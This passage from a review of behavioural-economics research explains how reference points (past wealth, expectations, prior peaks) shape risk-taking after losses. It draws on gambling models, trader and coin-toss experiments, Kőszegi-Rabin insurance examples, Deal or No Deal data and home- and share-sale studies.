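A new day is a plausible boundary too, but the evidence is mixed. Merkle and colleagues cite a study by Coval and Shumway in which futures traders who had made money in the morning took less risk in the afternoon, as they might if they kept one account for the day. Frino, Grant and Johnstone found the opposite in a similar setting. A trader can also settle one position and keep counting it in the day's total, so a sale doesn't necessarily close the account that governs the next decision.

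Forced sales are more informative because the investor doesn't choose when to sell. In a laboratory market run by Weber and Camerer, automatic sales after every period sharply reduced the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winning shares too early and hold losing ones too long. In *Fully Closed*, Meyer and Pagel (2022) studied real investors whose mutual funds had shut down and returned their money. Those who got back more than they had put in reinvested 83 percent of the proceeds, while those who got back less reinvested 40 percent. The gap remained statistically significant for more than six months. Many of the investors with losses reinvested nothing, and some left the stock market.

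This is hard to reconcile with a complete reset. If closing the account only moved the reference point fully to the present level, investors with the same cash in hand should behave alike whether they had made a gain or a loss. In the die experiment, people who had handed over a loss invested 22 cents less in the fourth round than in the first, which Merkle and colleagues interpreted as more caution than a fresh start would produce. This is only limited support, because people in the paper group who had lost also cut their investment by 16 cents over the same rounds. Still, the mutual fund and casino results suggest that after a large settled loss, people become more careful than someone with no history would be.

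The reference point can also move without any sale. Loos, Meyer and Pagel (2022), in *Consumption out of Fictitious Capital Gains and Selective Inattention*, examined a change in the purchase prices that investors saw in their online portfolios. After the change, some shares showed a gain although their owners had lost money on them, and the owners readily sold them and spent the supposed gains. So changing the displayed purchase price can sometimes move the reference point, which Merkle and colleagues could not reliably do by having people type a word. But investors did notice when the new price turned a real gain into an apparent loss.

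### Whether a reset protects the agent

Closing the account at 60 protects the example agent from gambles A and B, but the agent can still open a new account and lose again. Suppose it then loses 5 and has 55, with a reference point of 60. It now wants to win back 5 instead of 40, so it refuses gamble A but will accept a version one-eighth the size, with a one-in-ten chance of winning 5 and otherwise a loss of 0.625. The 1992 value function has the same shape at every scale, so the agent is drawn to this smaller bet just as it was drawn to A when it measured from 100.

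Resetting the reference point after every bet would prevent even this, but the agent would then ignore how much it had already lost. Suppose an agent with 60 is repeatedly offered an even chance of winning 60 or losing 20. The bet is good on average, so the agent takes it. If it loses, it takes the bet again at 40, and again at 20, when another loss would leave it with nothing, because it judges the third toss exactly as it judged the first. The chance of losing all three is one in eight. An agent that kept the account open would accept these tosses too, so resetting doesn't cause the risk of ruin, but it doesn't prevent it either.

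People seem to make the opposite mistake. The investors in Meyer and Pagel's data took less risk after a settled loss. According to the 2019 working paper version, someone with a well-chosen portfolio would have put all the money into a similar fund. The investors' caution had a cost because the investments they gave up were not long shots with poor average returns.

Any protection also depends on who decides when to settle. An agent that can choose will tend to keep a losing account open, as people do with losing shares, and an open account makes the next long shot attractive. Planning to stop after a loss may not solve this, since *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023) found that people who made such plans went on to chase their losses.

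## Why plans to stop after losses fail

A gambler who plans to leave a casino once they are $50 down makes that plan at their reference point, before they have lost anything. They have to carry it out when they are $50 below that point, where another loss hurts less than the same loss would have at the start, and a win would bring relief. If they then decide to keep playing, economists call the change of mind dynamic inconsistency, which means preferring one action in advance and another when the time comes, even though nothing unforeseen has happened.

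Barberis (2012), in *A Model of Casino Gambling*, worked out when gamblers abandon a plan to stop after losses. The gambler in the model has the value function and probability weights of Tversky and Kahneman (1992), and measures gains and losses all evening against the money they arrived with. They can bet on up to five fair coin tosses and may leave after any of them. Barberis computed the value of every possible plan for more than 8,000 combinations of parameters. Gamblers who entered typically planned to leave after losses and play on after gains, but then did the reverse, which a game of three tosses is enough to explain.

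### Three coin tosses

A gambler can bet $1 on each of up to three fair coin tosses. Her exponent of 0.88 and her probability weights are the 1992 values, but her loss weight is only 1.3. (With a loss weight above about 1.39, three tosses would not be enough to get her to start.) She values a single toss at −0.17, so she would refuse it on its own.

The best plan for three tosses is to leave if she loses the first, leave if she wins and then falls back to even, and otherwise play to the end. It gives her one chance in eight of winning $3, one in eight of winning $1, one in four of breaking even and one in two of losing $1. This is a long shot that she has built out of even bets. With the 1992 weights, the chance of winning $3 counts as 0.208 instead of 0.125, the chance of winning $1 as 0.083, and the chance of losing $1 as 0.454. The plan is worth

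2.63 × 0.208 + 1 × 0.083 − 1.3 × 0.454 = +0.04

where 2.63 is the value of winning $3. That is just above zero, so she starts.

After the first toss she compares stopping with the best way of going on, still measuring from the money she brought.

| Where she is | Tosses left | Value of stopping | Best value of going on | Planned | Does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 up | 2 | 1.00 | 0.89 | go on | stops |
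| $1 down | 2 | −1.30 | −1.02 | stop | goes on |
| $2 down | 1 | −2.39 | −2.26 | – | goes on |
| even, after a loss and a win | 1 | 0 | −0.17 | – | stops |

She breaks her plan whether she wins or loses the first toss. If she is $1 down, her best way to continue is a new plan to stop after a loss, under which she will quit if she falls to −$2 and toss once more if she gets back to even. She then breaks this plan too, tossing again at −$2 and quitting at even.

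The results of what she does are the mirror image of what she planned:

| Final result | Planned chance | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| +$3 | 1/8 | 0 |
| +$1 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| −$1 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| −$3 | 0 | 1/8 |

At the start she would have valued the second set of chances at −0.37 and stayed at home.

### What the weights do and what the reference point does

Without probability weights she would not enter, because the planned gamble would be worth −0.20 and even the best plan, which is to stop after a win and chase losses, would be worth −0.09. The weights therefore create both her wish to play and her plan to stop after losses. Most of their effect disappears after the first toss, because a $3 win is then either impossible or a one-in-four chance, which people overweight much less than one in eight.

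The agent would chase losses even without probability weighting, because the value function is convex below the reference point. With unweighted probabilities, one more toss from $1 down has a value of −1.20, against −1.30 for stopping. Weighting widens that difference, since an even chance of a loss counts as 0.45.

A fixed reference point does not by itself make an agent depart from its plan. If the agent also takes probabilities at face value, it maximizes the expected value of one fixed function of its final amount. It chases losses, but it expected to from the start. It departs from its plan when probability weighting leads it to plan something other than chasing losses.

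After a loss, the gambler's reference point determines whether she keeps to her plan. If she accepted the loss and measured from her new level, the best way to play the two remaining tosses would be worth −0.06 to her, so she would leave as planned. In this example, her reference point has to move about nine-tenths of the way to that level before the second toss for her to leave, far more than the Ohio State students' reference points moved in the questionnaire.

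### What traders do with their own limits

Heimer and colleagues compared traders' plans with their actions, using records from an online broker with 187,521 customers in more than 150 countries. The customers mostly bet on currency movements with borrowed money. The broker required them to set a loss limit and a gain limit whenever they opened a position, and closed the position automatically if the price reached either one. Before then, they could move either limit or close the position by hand.

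46 percent of traders most often set their loss limit closer than their gain limit, planning to stop sooner after losses. Another 32 percent most often set the gain limit closer, and 22 percent most often left the two at equal distances, the broker's default.

When a position was losing, traders most often moved the loss limit further away, a response nearly 20 percentage points more common than any other. When a position was winning, they most often sold by hand before the price reached the gain limit, a response nearly 25 points more common than any other. Traders who had planned to stop early after losses behaved much like everyone else. Adjusted for borrowing, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.9 percentage points wider than its loss limit and closed with a loss limit 5.5 points wider than its gain limit. Fewer than 40 percent of positions closed at a loss, but those losses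 were much larger than the gains.

A trader who moves a limit may have learned something new about the currency, though the median position lasted 3.6 hours, which left little time for news. The trader may also have set the limit loosely, knowing it was easy to change. An experiment can rule out both explanations.

### Plans that bind and plans that don't

In the main experiment, 295 people recruited online could bet 50 cents on a fair toss that either doubled the money or lost it. One group could bet once. A second group could bet up to 26 times and stop whenever they liked. A third group faced the same 26 tosses but first set a gain limit and a loss limit that they could not change.

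In the third group, 84 percent of those who chose to play set a loss limit nearer than their gain limit, and 7 percent did the reverse. On average, they planned to stop after gaining $7.99 or losing $4.20. Under these plans, people would have been 12 percentage points more likely to play past the third round if they had won the first toss than if they had lost it. In the group without limits, people were 27 percentage points less likely to play past the third round after winning the first toss than after losing it. This difference shrank over later rounds and had almost disappeared by the end, so their behavior was less extreme than that of a gambler who never quits.

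Different people made the plans and the free choices, so nobody in this comparison abandoned their own plan. A further experiment addressed this by having 149 people set limits and then telling some of them that they could override theirs. Of those who reached a limit, 80.7 percent went on betting. That figure covers gain limits as well as loss limits, so it overstates how often people chased losses.

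People seemed to want binding limits. About 95 percent of the group with fixed limits started to play, against 82 percent of the group free to stop at any time. Among those offered a single toss, the share was at least 20 points lower than in either of these groups. Some people apparently foresaw that they would not keep to a plan and played only if something would hold them to it. But limits that people could override attracted just as many players as fixed ones, although they restrained hardly anyone. Heimer and colleagues call this an "illusion of commitment", and they worry about a European rule that requires advisers to warn clients whose portfolio has lost 10 percent in a quarter. Such a warning works like a loss limit that the client may ignore, and it could encourage people to take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

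Telling participants that no plan could change their average winnings did not affect how many started betting, which counts against simple overoptimism as the explanation. In another test, 148 people could keep their money or take one of two single gambles. One gamble had the skewed chances of the planned bets, and the other had the chances of the actual bets. About three-quarters gambled, and 77 percent of those chose the gamble that matched the planned bets. This agrees with Barberis's account, in which people start because a plan turns even bets into a long shot.

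### Failing to foresee that the reference point will move

The gambler with three tosses keeps one reference point and misjudges how probabilities will look to her later. An investor can also go wrong by misjudging where their reference point will be. *Failing to Foresee the Updating of the Reference Point Leads to Time-Inconsistent Investment* (Strub and Li, 2020) compares investors who know how their reference point will move with investors who don't.

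Whether an investor judges bets one at a time or together can change the risks they take. Suppose each of two tosses has an equal chance of winning $2 or losing $1. The investor weights losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, with no diminishing sensitivity or probability weighting, and the reference point moves to the current level after every toss. One toss judged alone is worth 1 − 1.125 = −0.125. Two tosses judged together give one chance in four of winning $4, one in two of winning $1 and one in four of losing $2, which is worth 1 + 0.5 − 1.125 = +0.375.

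An investor who foresees the update knows that each toss will feel like a separate bet, and refuses both. One who doesn't foresee it accepts the pair, plays once, and then refuses the second toss whatever happened in the first. In this example, the investor who doesn't foresee the update takes more risk than the one who does, but less than planned.

Strub and Li conclude that only one of the frameworks they compared predicts realistic investment behaviour. In that framework, the investor doesn't foresee that the reference point will change, makes a new best plan at each step, and doesn't derive each reference point from the previous one. The θ rule does derive each reference point from the previous one, and it also fitted the data from the Mannheim students poorly.

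Heimer and colleagues found that this kind of mistake doesn't fit their coin-toss data. A likely reason is that the investor in the example quits after a loss instead of chasing it. The two results are compatible if people adapt over the months of an investment but hardly at all between tosses a few seconds apart.

### Gambling until the money runs out

Barberis's gambler has to stop after five tosses. *Until the Bitter End*, by Ebert and Strack, removes the deadline and allows a wider choice of bets. It shows that a gambler with probability weights who doesn't foresee changing their mind will then never stop, even when the bets lose money on average.

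The proof relies on the appeal of small long shots. Under the 1992 estimates, people treat a 1-in-37 chance as nearly one in ten. A $1 bet on a single roulette number, which pays $35, therefore has a value of +0.16 even to someone who weights losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, although it loses 2.7 cents on average. A gambler who can't find such a bet can construct one by planning to quit after a small loss and otherwise keep playing for a large gain. After the small loss, the same kind of plan looks just as good from the new level, so the gambler adopts it and stays. In a casino where the odds are against the player, the gambler repeats this until bankrupt.

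The result holds wherever the reference point is, and even if it moves, as long as the gambler treats it as fixed when deciding. So settling a loss stops the gambler with three tosses but would not stop this one, who gambles for the overweighted chance of a big win and not to get back to a reference point.

Ebert and Strack themselves consider the prediction unrealistic and present it as a reason to doubt models that combine probability weighting with a complete lack of foresight. The prediction fails if the gambler's probability weighting is weak relative to his loss aversion, or if he can't get small, skewed bets. Barberis's gambler sometimes quits because, with five even tosses at fixed stakes, he soon runs out of skewed bets.

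*Randomized Strategies and Prospect Theory in a Dynamic Context* (2014) shows that a gambler in the same model may stop voluntarily if allowed to leave the decision partly to chance, for instance by tossing a coin. A gambler who can't do this quits only if leaving now beats every plan for staying, but with a coin the best plan can include some chance of leaving at once. A gambler who keeps making such plans may eventually get the toss that means leaving, and stop.

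That reply doesn't show that a gambler who is losing will stop. Hu and colleagues also allowed randomized decisions, but they fixed every bet at $1 and set a deadline of up to 20 bets, so the gambler couldn't construct arbitrarily small long shots. In their model, a gambler without foresight stopped after gains but never after losses, while one who could commit to the original plan did stop after losses. The prediction of endless gambling thus depends on details of the model, but the failure to stop when behind occurs in several versions of it.

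### What binding can do

Being able to bind herself to a plan affects whether the gambler with three tosses plays at all, as well as when she stops. If she foresees her changes of mind and can't prevent them, she values the game at −0.37 and refuses it. According to He, Hu and colleagues, Barberis's gamblers of this kind never enter the casino. If she can bind herself, she values the game at +0.04 and plays. A binding limit therefore protects someone who would have gambled anyway, but it leads someone who would have stayed away to gamble, and in a real casino even the planned bets lose money on average.

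In simulations of their own experiment, Heimer and colleagues found that a gambler with foresight would pay up to 166 percent of a single stake for a binding limit. The estimate assumes that the gambler's original plan should be respected, which isn't obvious when the plan came from overweighting small chances. To support the assumption, they asked 160 people after the first toss for the most they were willing to lose and to gain in total, including that toss. Whether they had just won or lost, people set gain limits two to three times their loss limits. Asking about total gains and losses was enough to bring back the original plan, and may be a simpler remedy than a binding limit.

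Neither remedy would appeal to an agent that does not distort probabilities and keeps its reference point at 100. At 60 it accepts gamble A, the one-in-ten chance of winning back 40. It would have made the same choice if asked at 100 what to do at 60, so it has no reason to bind itself to refuse, and someone else would have to impose any loss limit.

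## When the reference point is what the agent expected

An agent that has fallen from 100 to 60 may measure from 100 because it used to have 100, or because it expected to have 100 now. The difference matters only if the agent saw the fall coming. If two colleagues on the same salary take the same pay cut in June, the one who finds out on payday will probably feel it more that month than the one who learned of it in March.

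Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, define the reference point as a person's recent beliefs about the outcome, extending a model they had published the year before. An employee who expected $100,000 and gets $90,000 feels a loss, even if $90,000 is more than they have ever earned. By the same reasoning, an agent that fully expected 60 and gets 60 has lost nothing, and shouldn't want a long shot to win anything back.

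### Consumption and surprise

In the model, each outcome produces two kinds of utility. Consumption utility, m, is the ordinary benefit of having an amount w, whatever the person expected. Gain-loss utility, μ, depends on how that benefit compares with the benefit of the reference amount r:

u(w | r) = m(w) + μ(m(w) − m(r))

The function μ has the shape of Kahneman and Tversky's value function, with loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity.

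Because people are often unsure what to expect, the reference point can be a probability distribution. The person compares the outcome with every amount they thought possible and weights each comparison by the probability they gave that amount. Someone who expected either nothing or $100 with equal chances, and who receives $50, has a gain of $50 compared with nothing and a loss of $50 compared with $100, each at half weight. Under loss aversion the loss outweighs the gain, so the mixture is unpleasant overall. If the outcome is uncertain, the model also averages over the possible outcomes.

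Kőszegi and Rabin use probabilities without distorting them, and they acknowledge that this will make some predictions wrong, for instance about insurance against unlikely losses. For sums of a hundred or a thousand dollars, they treat consumption utility as linear, so m(w) = w.

### One insurance decision, three expectations

Their main example is a person who faces a 50 percent chance of having to pay $100 and can remove the risk by paying $55. We can ignore diminishing sensitivity for now and assume that a dollar gained adds 1 to gain-loss utility and a dollar lost subtracts 3. Each dollar also counts once as consumption, so a lost dollar lowers total utility by 4 and a gained dollar raises it by 2, which is the conventional two-to-one loss aversion.

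| What she expected | Pay $55 | Face the risk | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| to lose nothing | −220 | −200 | face the risk |
| to pay $55 | −55 | −90 | pay |
| to face the risk | −115 | −100 | face the risk |

If she expected to lose nothing, paying $55 for insurance counts as a loss of 55 on top of the money itself. The risk costs $50 on average, all of which also counts as a loss, so she goes without insurance. Diminishing sensitivity makes her even more willing to take the risk. With the 1992 value function as μ, she would pay at most about $47.50 to remove it.

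If she expected to pay $55, paying it is neither a gain nor a loss. Without insurance, she has an even chance of paying nothing, a gain of $55, or paying $100, a loss of $45. Losses weigh three times as much as gains, so she buys the insurance. Kőszegi and Rabin connect this with Kahneman and Tversky's earlier idea that people don't feel money spent on a budgeted purchase as a loss.

If she expected to face the risk, she already sees both paying nothing and paying $100 as possible. Paying $55 would then feel partly like a gain (compared with $100) and partly like a loss (compared with nothing). Facing the risk also brings mixed feelings, but it costs $5 less on average, and she prefers it. A person is less averse to a risk she already expected to bear than to the same risk when it is new. Kőszegi and Rabin call this an endowment effect for risk, by analogy with the finding that people ask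 more for a mug they own than they would pay to get it.

### Plans that hold up and choices made early

If she knows in advance that the decision is coming, her expectations should depend on what she plans to do. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that she predicts her own behaviour correctly, so she can't expect to buy insurance if she knows she will back out. Her plan must be one she would want to carry out once she had come to expect it, which they call an unacclimating personal equilibrium.

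At $55 both plans pass this test, as the table shows, so she carries out whichever one she expects to. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that she picks the plan that leaves her better off (the preferred personal equilibrium). Insuring is worth −55 and facing the risk −100, so she plans to insure and does.

A premium of $80 is too high for this to work. Expecting to pay it and then paying it would be worth −80, but once she expects to pay, going without insurance is worth −40, because she has an even chance of saving the whole $80. She knows she would back out, so her only remaining plan is to face the risk, which is worth −100. With these numbers, she insures only if the premium is below about $67.

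She can do better if she signs the contract months ahead. By the time the outcome arrives she has got used to her choice, so that choice sets the reference point. She compares −80 with −100 and insures, and would do so at any premium up to $100. Kőszegi and Rabin call this a choice-acclimating personal equilibrium. They prove that if gain-loss utility has no diminishing sensitivity, someone who takes the safer of two options when deciding late will never take the riskier one when committing early. In the casino example, being able to commit made a gambler willing to play because she overweighted the small chance of a big win, but here commitment can only make a person more cautious.

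Kőszegi and Rabin also calculate how much the same person would pay to get rid of a single coin toss in different circumstances. She has about $1 million, she wins or loses $100 on the toss, and the model again includes diminishing sensitivity.

| Situation | Most she would pay to avoid the toss |
|---|---|
| Surprised, had expected the higher amount | −$33 |
| Surprised, had expected the average | $9 |
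| Surprised, had expected a similar risk | $4 |
| Saw the choice coming, decides late | $48 |
| Saw the choice coming, commits early | $71 |

The negative figure means she would give up the toss only for a sure amount at least $33 above its average. She had counted on the higher amount, so the toss is her only chance of avoiding a loss. The convex loss region is again the cause, and in this table it makes her seek risk only after an unpleasant surprise.

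### Whether a foreseen fall still provokes a long shot

An agent that was certain it would fall to 60 uses 60 as its reference point, so it refuses gamble A, the one-in-ten chance of winning 40.

Suppose instead the agent thought a fall to 60 was as likely as staying at 100. Its reference point is now 100 or 60 with equal weight. In gain-loss utility, keeping 60 is worth half of −57.8, or −28.9. Gamble A is worth half of −57.7 (measured from 100) plus half of −5.8 (measured from 60), or about −31.7, so the agent refuses it by a wide margin. Because A was only barely attractive from 100, the agent would refuse it even if it had thought the fall only 2 percent likely.

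Consumption utility makes refusal even more likely, because Gamble A loses 0.5 on average and the agent also cares about the money itself. If consumption utility has the same weight as gain-loss utility, an agent that was completely surprised by the fall values keeping its money at 60 − 57.8 = 2.2 and the gamble at 59.5 − 57.7 = 1.8. It therefore refuses, even though its reference point is still 100. Any weight on consumption above about 0.2 would be enough to make it refuse.

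Consumption utility doesn't always prevent gambling for resurrection, however. An agent that had expected to keep 140 would still take gamble B, the one-in-twenty chance of winning 80, with consumption at equal weight. It prefers B by only 0.06, but B's average loss is smaller and winning would bring the agent up to what it expected.

Probability weighting has a much larger effect. With the 1992 weights, an agent measuring from 100 prefers A by about eight points, and one measuring from 60 dislikes it by only about two. An agent that gave the fall an even chance would therefore accept A, and would refuse only if it thought the fall at least about three-quarters likely. So a warning works very well for an agent that takes probabilities at face value, but a person who overweights small chances must be fairly sure the setback is coming for the warning to protect them.

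Some evidence suggests that people are careful with losses they have seen coming. Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment by Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre, who paid students for their performance in one session and warned them that they could lose money in a second session some weeks later. Most of the students avoided risk in the second session, even when losses were likely, a situation in which laboratory subjects usually seek risk. In Sydnor's study of home insurance, the typical customer paid about $100 more a year to lower the deductible (the part of a claim that the customer pays) from $1,000 to $500. With a 5 percent chance of a claim, the extra cover was worth about $25 a year on average. Neither result is conclusive, since people also have other reasons to like insurance, but both fit the idea that a planned payment doesn't feel like a loss while an accident does.

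In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, investors who hold on to losing shares are measuring from the price they expected to get, rather than from the purchase price, as the usual explanation has it. Most people who buy a share or a house expect to make money, so an unexpected loss makes them seek risk. Someone who buys a very risky share knowing it may well fall should be less desperate to break even, and someone who expected a large profit may refuse to sell at a small one. An agent that had 100, expected to reach 140 and still has 100 is 40 below its reference point, just like the agent that fell from 100 to 60, even though it has lost nothing.

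### How long a surprise lasts

An agent that unexpectedly falls to 60 soon knows that it has 60. If its reference point changed as soon as its beliefs did, a surprise could never lead it to gamble. Kőszegi and Rabin therefore use lagged beliefs as the reference point. In their example, a person learns that a long-expected $100 will not arrive. She corrects her expectations immediately, but five minutes later, when the money fails to come, she still feels its absence as a loss.

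During the lag, a surprise loss has the same effect as it would if the reference point were still the earlier status quo. The model doesn't specify how long the lag is, which Kőszegi and Rabin call a weakness. *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2009) extends the model to choices over several periods. It assumes that old expectations govern any decision made in the same period as the news, and that the person has fully absorbed the news by the next period. In the adaptation rule, θ is 0 until the period ends and 1 afterward. Kőszegi and Rabin note that this rules out gradual adjustment, which the students at Ohio State seemed to show.

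Whoever applies the model must choose how long a period lasts. The choice matters a lot because an agent that has just had bad news is prone to taking harmful long shots until the period ends. If a period lasts a year rather than an hour, the agent may see a great many long shots before it recovers. Recovery may also depend on more than time. Heffetz (2018), in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?*, tested whether a belief has to sink in before it affects behaviour, using visual and physical impressions of the probabilities to help it sink in, and found mixed support.

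### Whether expecting to gamble makes gambling attractive

Expecting to take a risk makes a person less averse to it, so a plan to gamble can be self-fulfilling. O'Donoghue and Sprenger work through a coin toss that loses $10 or wins somewhat more. With the loss weights used above for the insurance case and any prize between $10 and $20, people with identical tastes will do what they expected to do, whether that was to play or to refuse.

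This works only for bets with a decent average payoff. Suppose gain-loss utility has loss aversion but no diminishing sensitivity. Then, whatever the person expected, an extra dollar in a bad outcome is worth at least as much to her as an extra dollar in a good one. A bet that adds risk and loses money on average is therefore never worth taking, even if she planned on it. With the curved 1992 function, expecting to take such a bet could in principle make it worth taking, but this doesn't happen with gamble A. An agent that has 60 and fully expects to take A would value carrying out the plan at −3.2 and keeping its 60 at −2.1, before counting the average loss. So expecting to gamble weakens the loss aversion that would otherwise restrain an agent, but isn't by itself a reason to take a long shot that loses money on average.

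Kőszegi and Rabin show that a wide enough range of expectations makes a person almost neutral towards small risks. In their example, the woman who would pay $48 to avoid a $100 coin toss would pay only 56 cents if she also faced an unavoidable risk of up to $1,000 either way. Most people face risks of that size from their jobs, their health and their cars. If they kept all of them in mind, the reference point would hardly affect their choices about small gambles. It matters in those choices only if people consider each gamble more or less on its own, and the model doesn't explain when they do.

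### When a hope becomes a burden

In the model of early commitment, a person can choose an option that is worse in every possible outcome. Suppose someone with the same loss weights must commit, well in advance, to either paying $105 for certain or facing a 90 percent chance of paying $100. She would always pay less by taking the risk, but its 10 percent chance of paying nothing gives her a hope that makes paying $100 feel like a loss. The risk is worth −108 to her and the certain payment −105, so she pays the $105.

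Economists call the worse option in such a pair stochastically dominated. Kőszegi and Rabin defend the prediction with the example of a prisoner who would be happier with no chance of release than with a very small one. They also cite experiments by Gneezy, List and Wu, in which people valued some gambles at less than the worst possible prize. In the model, a person who decides late never chooses the dominated option, because her expectations are already fixed and more money is always better.

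Masatlioglu and Raymond (2016), in *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence*, worked out exactly when the early-committing person chooses dominated options. If gain-loss utility is a pair of straight lines and has the same weight as consumption utility, she avoids them whenever losses count no more than twice as much as gains within gain-loss utility. Above that, she will choose some dominated option. The insurance example uses a weight of three, and many published applications use two or more. With diminishing sensitivity, the range of loss weights at which she avoids dominated options can shrink to nothing. Masatlioglu and Raymond show this for a square-root curve, and it also holds for the 1992 curve, since both become infinitely steep close to the reference point. They also warn that researchers can't use a loss weight estimated in one model in another, and the 2.25 in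 the example of the agent with 60 is open to that objection.

They also found that early commitment is equivalent to a kind of probability weighting without any gains or losses. At a loss weight of two, the person behaves as if she squared the probability of the best outcome. A 10 percent chance of winning counts as 1 percent, whereas people in the 1992 experiment treated it as about 19 percent. Such a person would strongly dislike gamble A. With a weight of three, she would refuse a free ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning 40. So the assumption that most strongly discourages long shots can also make an agent refuse free chances to win, and it conflicts with much of the evidence on how people treat small probabilities.

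In earlier theories of disappointment, by Bell, by Loomes and Sugden, and by Gul, a person measures an outcome against what the chosen gamble led them to expect. But these theories reduce the gamble to a single number, such as its average utility, instead of keeping the whole distribution. With only two possible prizes and linear gain-loss utility, the version in Bell and in Loomes and Sugden makes the same predictions as Kőszegi and Rabin's model with early commitment. With three or more prizes the predictions differ, and Masatlioglu and Raymond prove that only someone with no reference dependence could fit both models.

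For an agent that has just lost money, the more important difference is when the reference point forms. In the disappointment models it always forms after the choice, so an unexpected loss does not make the agent risk-seeking. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model such a loss can, because the agent still measures outcomes against its old expectation when it chooses.

### Testing for an endowment effect for risk

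A disappointment model predicts the same attitude to a gamble whether a person started out with the gamble in mind or with a sure amount. Kőszegi and Rabin's model predicts a difference, and Sprenger (2015) tested that prediction in *An Endowment Effect for Risk*.

The main experiment had 136 students at the University of California, San Diego. Half chose repeatedly between a fixed gamble and a series of sure amounts. The other half chose between a fixed sure amount and gambles whose chance of winning changed from one question to the next. Sprenger assumed that the fixed option, which always came first, would act as the reference point.

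A gamble that pays $30 or nothing with equal probability is worth $15 on average. With the loss weights from the insurance case, a person whose reference point is the gamble should trade it for any sure amount over $15. A person whose reference point is a sure $10 should give up the $10 only for at least a 50 percent chance of $30, although a 33 percent chance would match it on average.

The students behaved much like this. Those who started from the gamble were close to neutral about risk, and those who started from the sure amount avoided it. In the working version of the paper (Sprenger, 2010), the second group was three to four times as likely to show risk aversion. O'Donoghue and Sprenger, describing the published results, give a smaller difference of about 75 percent. A second experiment asked the same people both kinds of question, with 76 participants in the working version. When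 the sure $10 was the fixed option, 54 percent preferred it to the even chance of $30, compared with 32 percent when the gamble was fixed.

This is good evidence that a reference point can be a whole gamble, but it supports the rest of the theory less well. Sprenger points out that the preferred plan should not depend on which option stays fixed, because a person who foresees the choice has the same two options either way. The students seem to have measured from whatever they looked at first rather than from a correct forecast of their own behaviour. The gambles also involved only winnings, so they can't show what people do after a disappointment. Clist, D'Exelle and Verschoor (2021), in *An endowment effect for risk levels*, studied the question in a laboratory in Uganda.

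### Bad news on a game show

The television game *Deal or No Deal* more closely resembles the situation of an agent that has fallen short of its expectations. A contestant picks one of 26 closed briefcases, each containing a different sum. She then opens some of the others, learning which sums hers does not contain, and a banker offers her a sure amount to stop. If she refuses, she opens more briefcases and gets a new offer, for up to nine rounds.

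The contestant never pays anything, so she can't lose relative to the money she arrived with. But if she opens a briefcase containing a large prize, her expected winnings drop sharply. If that drop affected her appetite for risk in a way that the change in the sums at stake didn't account for, the effect would be hard to explain with the status quo as her reference point.

Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008), in *Deal or No Deal?*, analysed the decisions of 151 contestants: 51 Dutch, 47 German and 53 American. The average prize at the start was about €400,000 in the Netherlands, €100,000 in the United States and €25,000 in Germany. Contestants whose expectations had collapsed became less averse to risk and more likely to turn down offers. The producers seem to have understood this, since the banker offered unlucky contestants a higher percentage of the average remaining prize.

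Unlucky contestants are also playing for smaller sums, which could itself make them less cautious. To separate the two effects, Post and colleagues had students play the game in classrooms with prizes that differed by a factor of ten. Prize size mattered much less than what had happened earlier in the game. A version of prospect theory in which the reference point adjusts only partly to the news explained much of the behavior that expected utility theory could not.

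Contestants who had been very lucky also became less averse to risk. Kőszegi and Rabin's model can accommodate this, because winnings beyond what a person expected cushion later losses, like the open gains in the die experiment. So a larger appetite for risk doesn't by itself mean that someone is trying to win back a loss.

Lower risk aversion also does not amount to gambling for resurrection. The banker's offers start at less than 10 percent of the average remaining prize and approach 100 percent only in the later rounds, so most refusals are good bets on average. The show does establish, with sums that most experiments could not afford, that people respond to a fall in what they expected even when they have lost nothing they owned.

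It is harder to say which expectation the contestants were measuring from. By the time a contestant has an unlucky round, she has turned down several offers, and the one she regrets refusing may be the best of them.

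## When the reference point is the highest level reached

Anyone whose fortunes have risen and then fallen has a previous peak, which for a *Deal or No Deal* contestant is the best offer she has refused. This peak can affect their appetite for risk in several ways. They may feel worse off than they were at the peak and want to get back to it. If they manage other people's money, a high-water-mark contract may pay them a bonus only for gains above the peak, or a drawdown limit may forbid them to fall more than a set fraction below it. The example agent has 60 after a peak of 140, and its next choice depends on whether 140 is a level it wants to regain, the level above which it earns a bonus, or the level that determines how far it may fall.

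### Owners who wait for the old high

Gneezy (2005), in *Updating the Reference Level*, ran an experiment on how earlier gains and losses change people's risk-taking by shifting their reference point. The historical peak was the reference point that best fit the participants' behaviour. The Mannheim students gave the highest price hardly any weight, but they reported how a sale would feel, while Gneezy studied the risks people took.

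Quispe-Torreblanca, Hume and colleagues (2025), in *At the Top of the Mind*, looked for the effect of peak prices in real sales. Their housing data are a random sample of about 3.6 million purchases from the official register of home sales in England and Wales from 1995 to 2019. Their share data cover about 8,800 customers of Barclays Stockbroking, a British online broker, from 2012 to 2016. They counted a price as a peak if it was the highest since the owner bought and remained the highest for at least a week (for shares) or three quarters (for homes). Without that waiting time, a steadily rising price would set a new peak every day.

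The table shows how often owners sold. The stock figures cover only days on which the investor sold at least one holding, because keeping the others on those days was probably a deliberate choice. The housing figures are per quarter.

| Current price | Shares sold | Homes sold |
|---|---|---|
| below the purchase price | 11.4% | 0.75% |
| above the purchase price, below the peak | 17.1% | 0.85% |
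| above both | 26.1% | 1.16% |

Investors were much more willing to sell a share once it had passed its old peak than when it had only passed its purchase price. For homes, the peak mattered more than the purchase price. But after adjusting for property type, region and years of ownership, Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues found that the two prices mattered about equally, and that a home above both was nearly twice as likely to sell as one below both.

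The table has three rows because a price above the peak is always above the purchase price. The data are therefore equally consistent with two separate effects and with a single effect of the purchase price that the peak strengthens.

Houses have no daily quoted price, so the researchers estimated each home's value from local price indices. House prices also tend to peak on the same few dates, and a recovering market might bring out sellers for reasons unrelated to old highs. But the jump at the peak remained after the researchers controlled for fixed differences between properties and for general conditions in each quarter.

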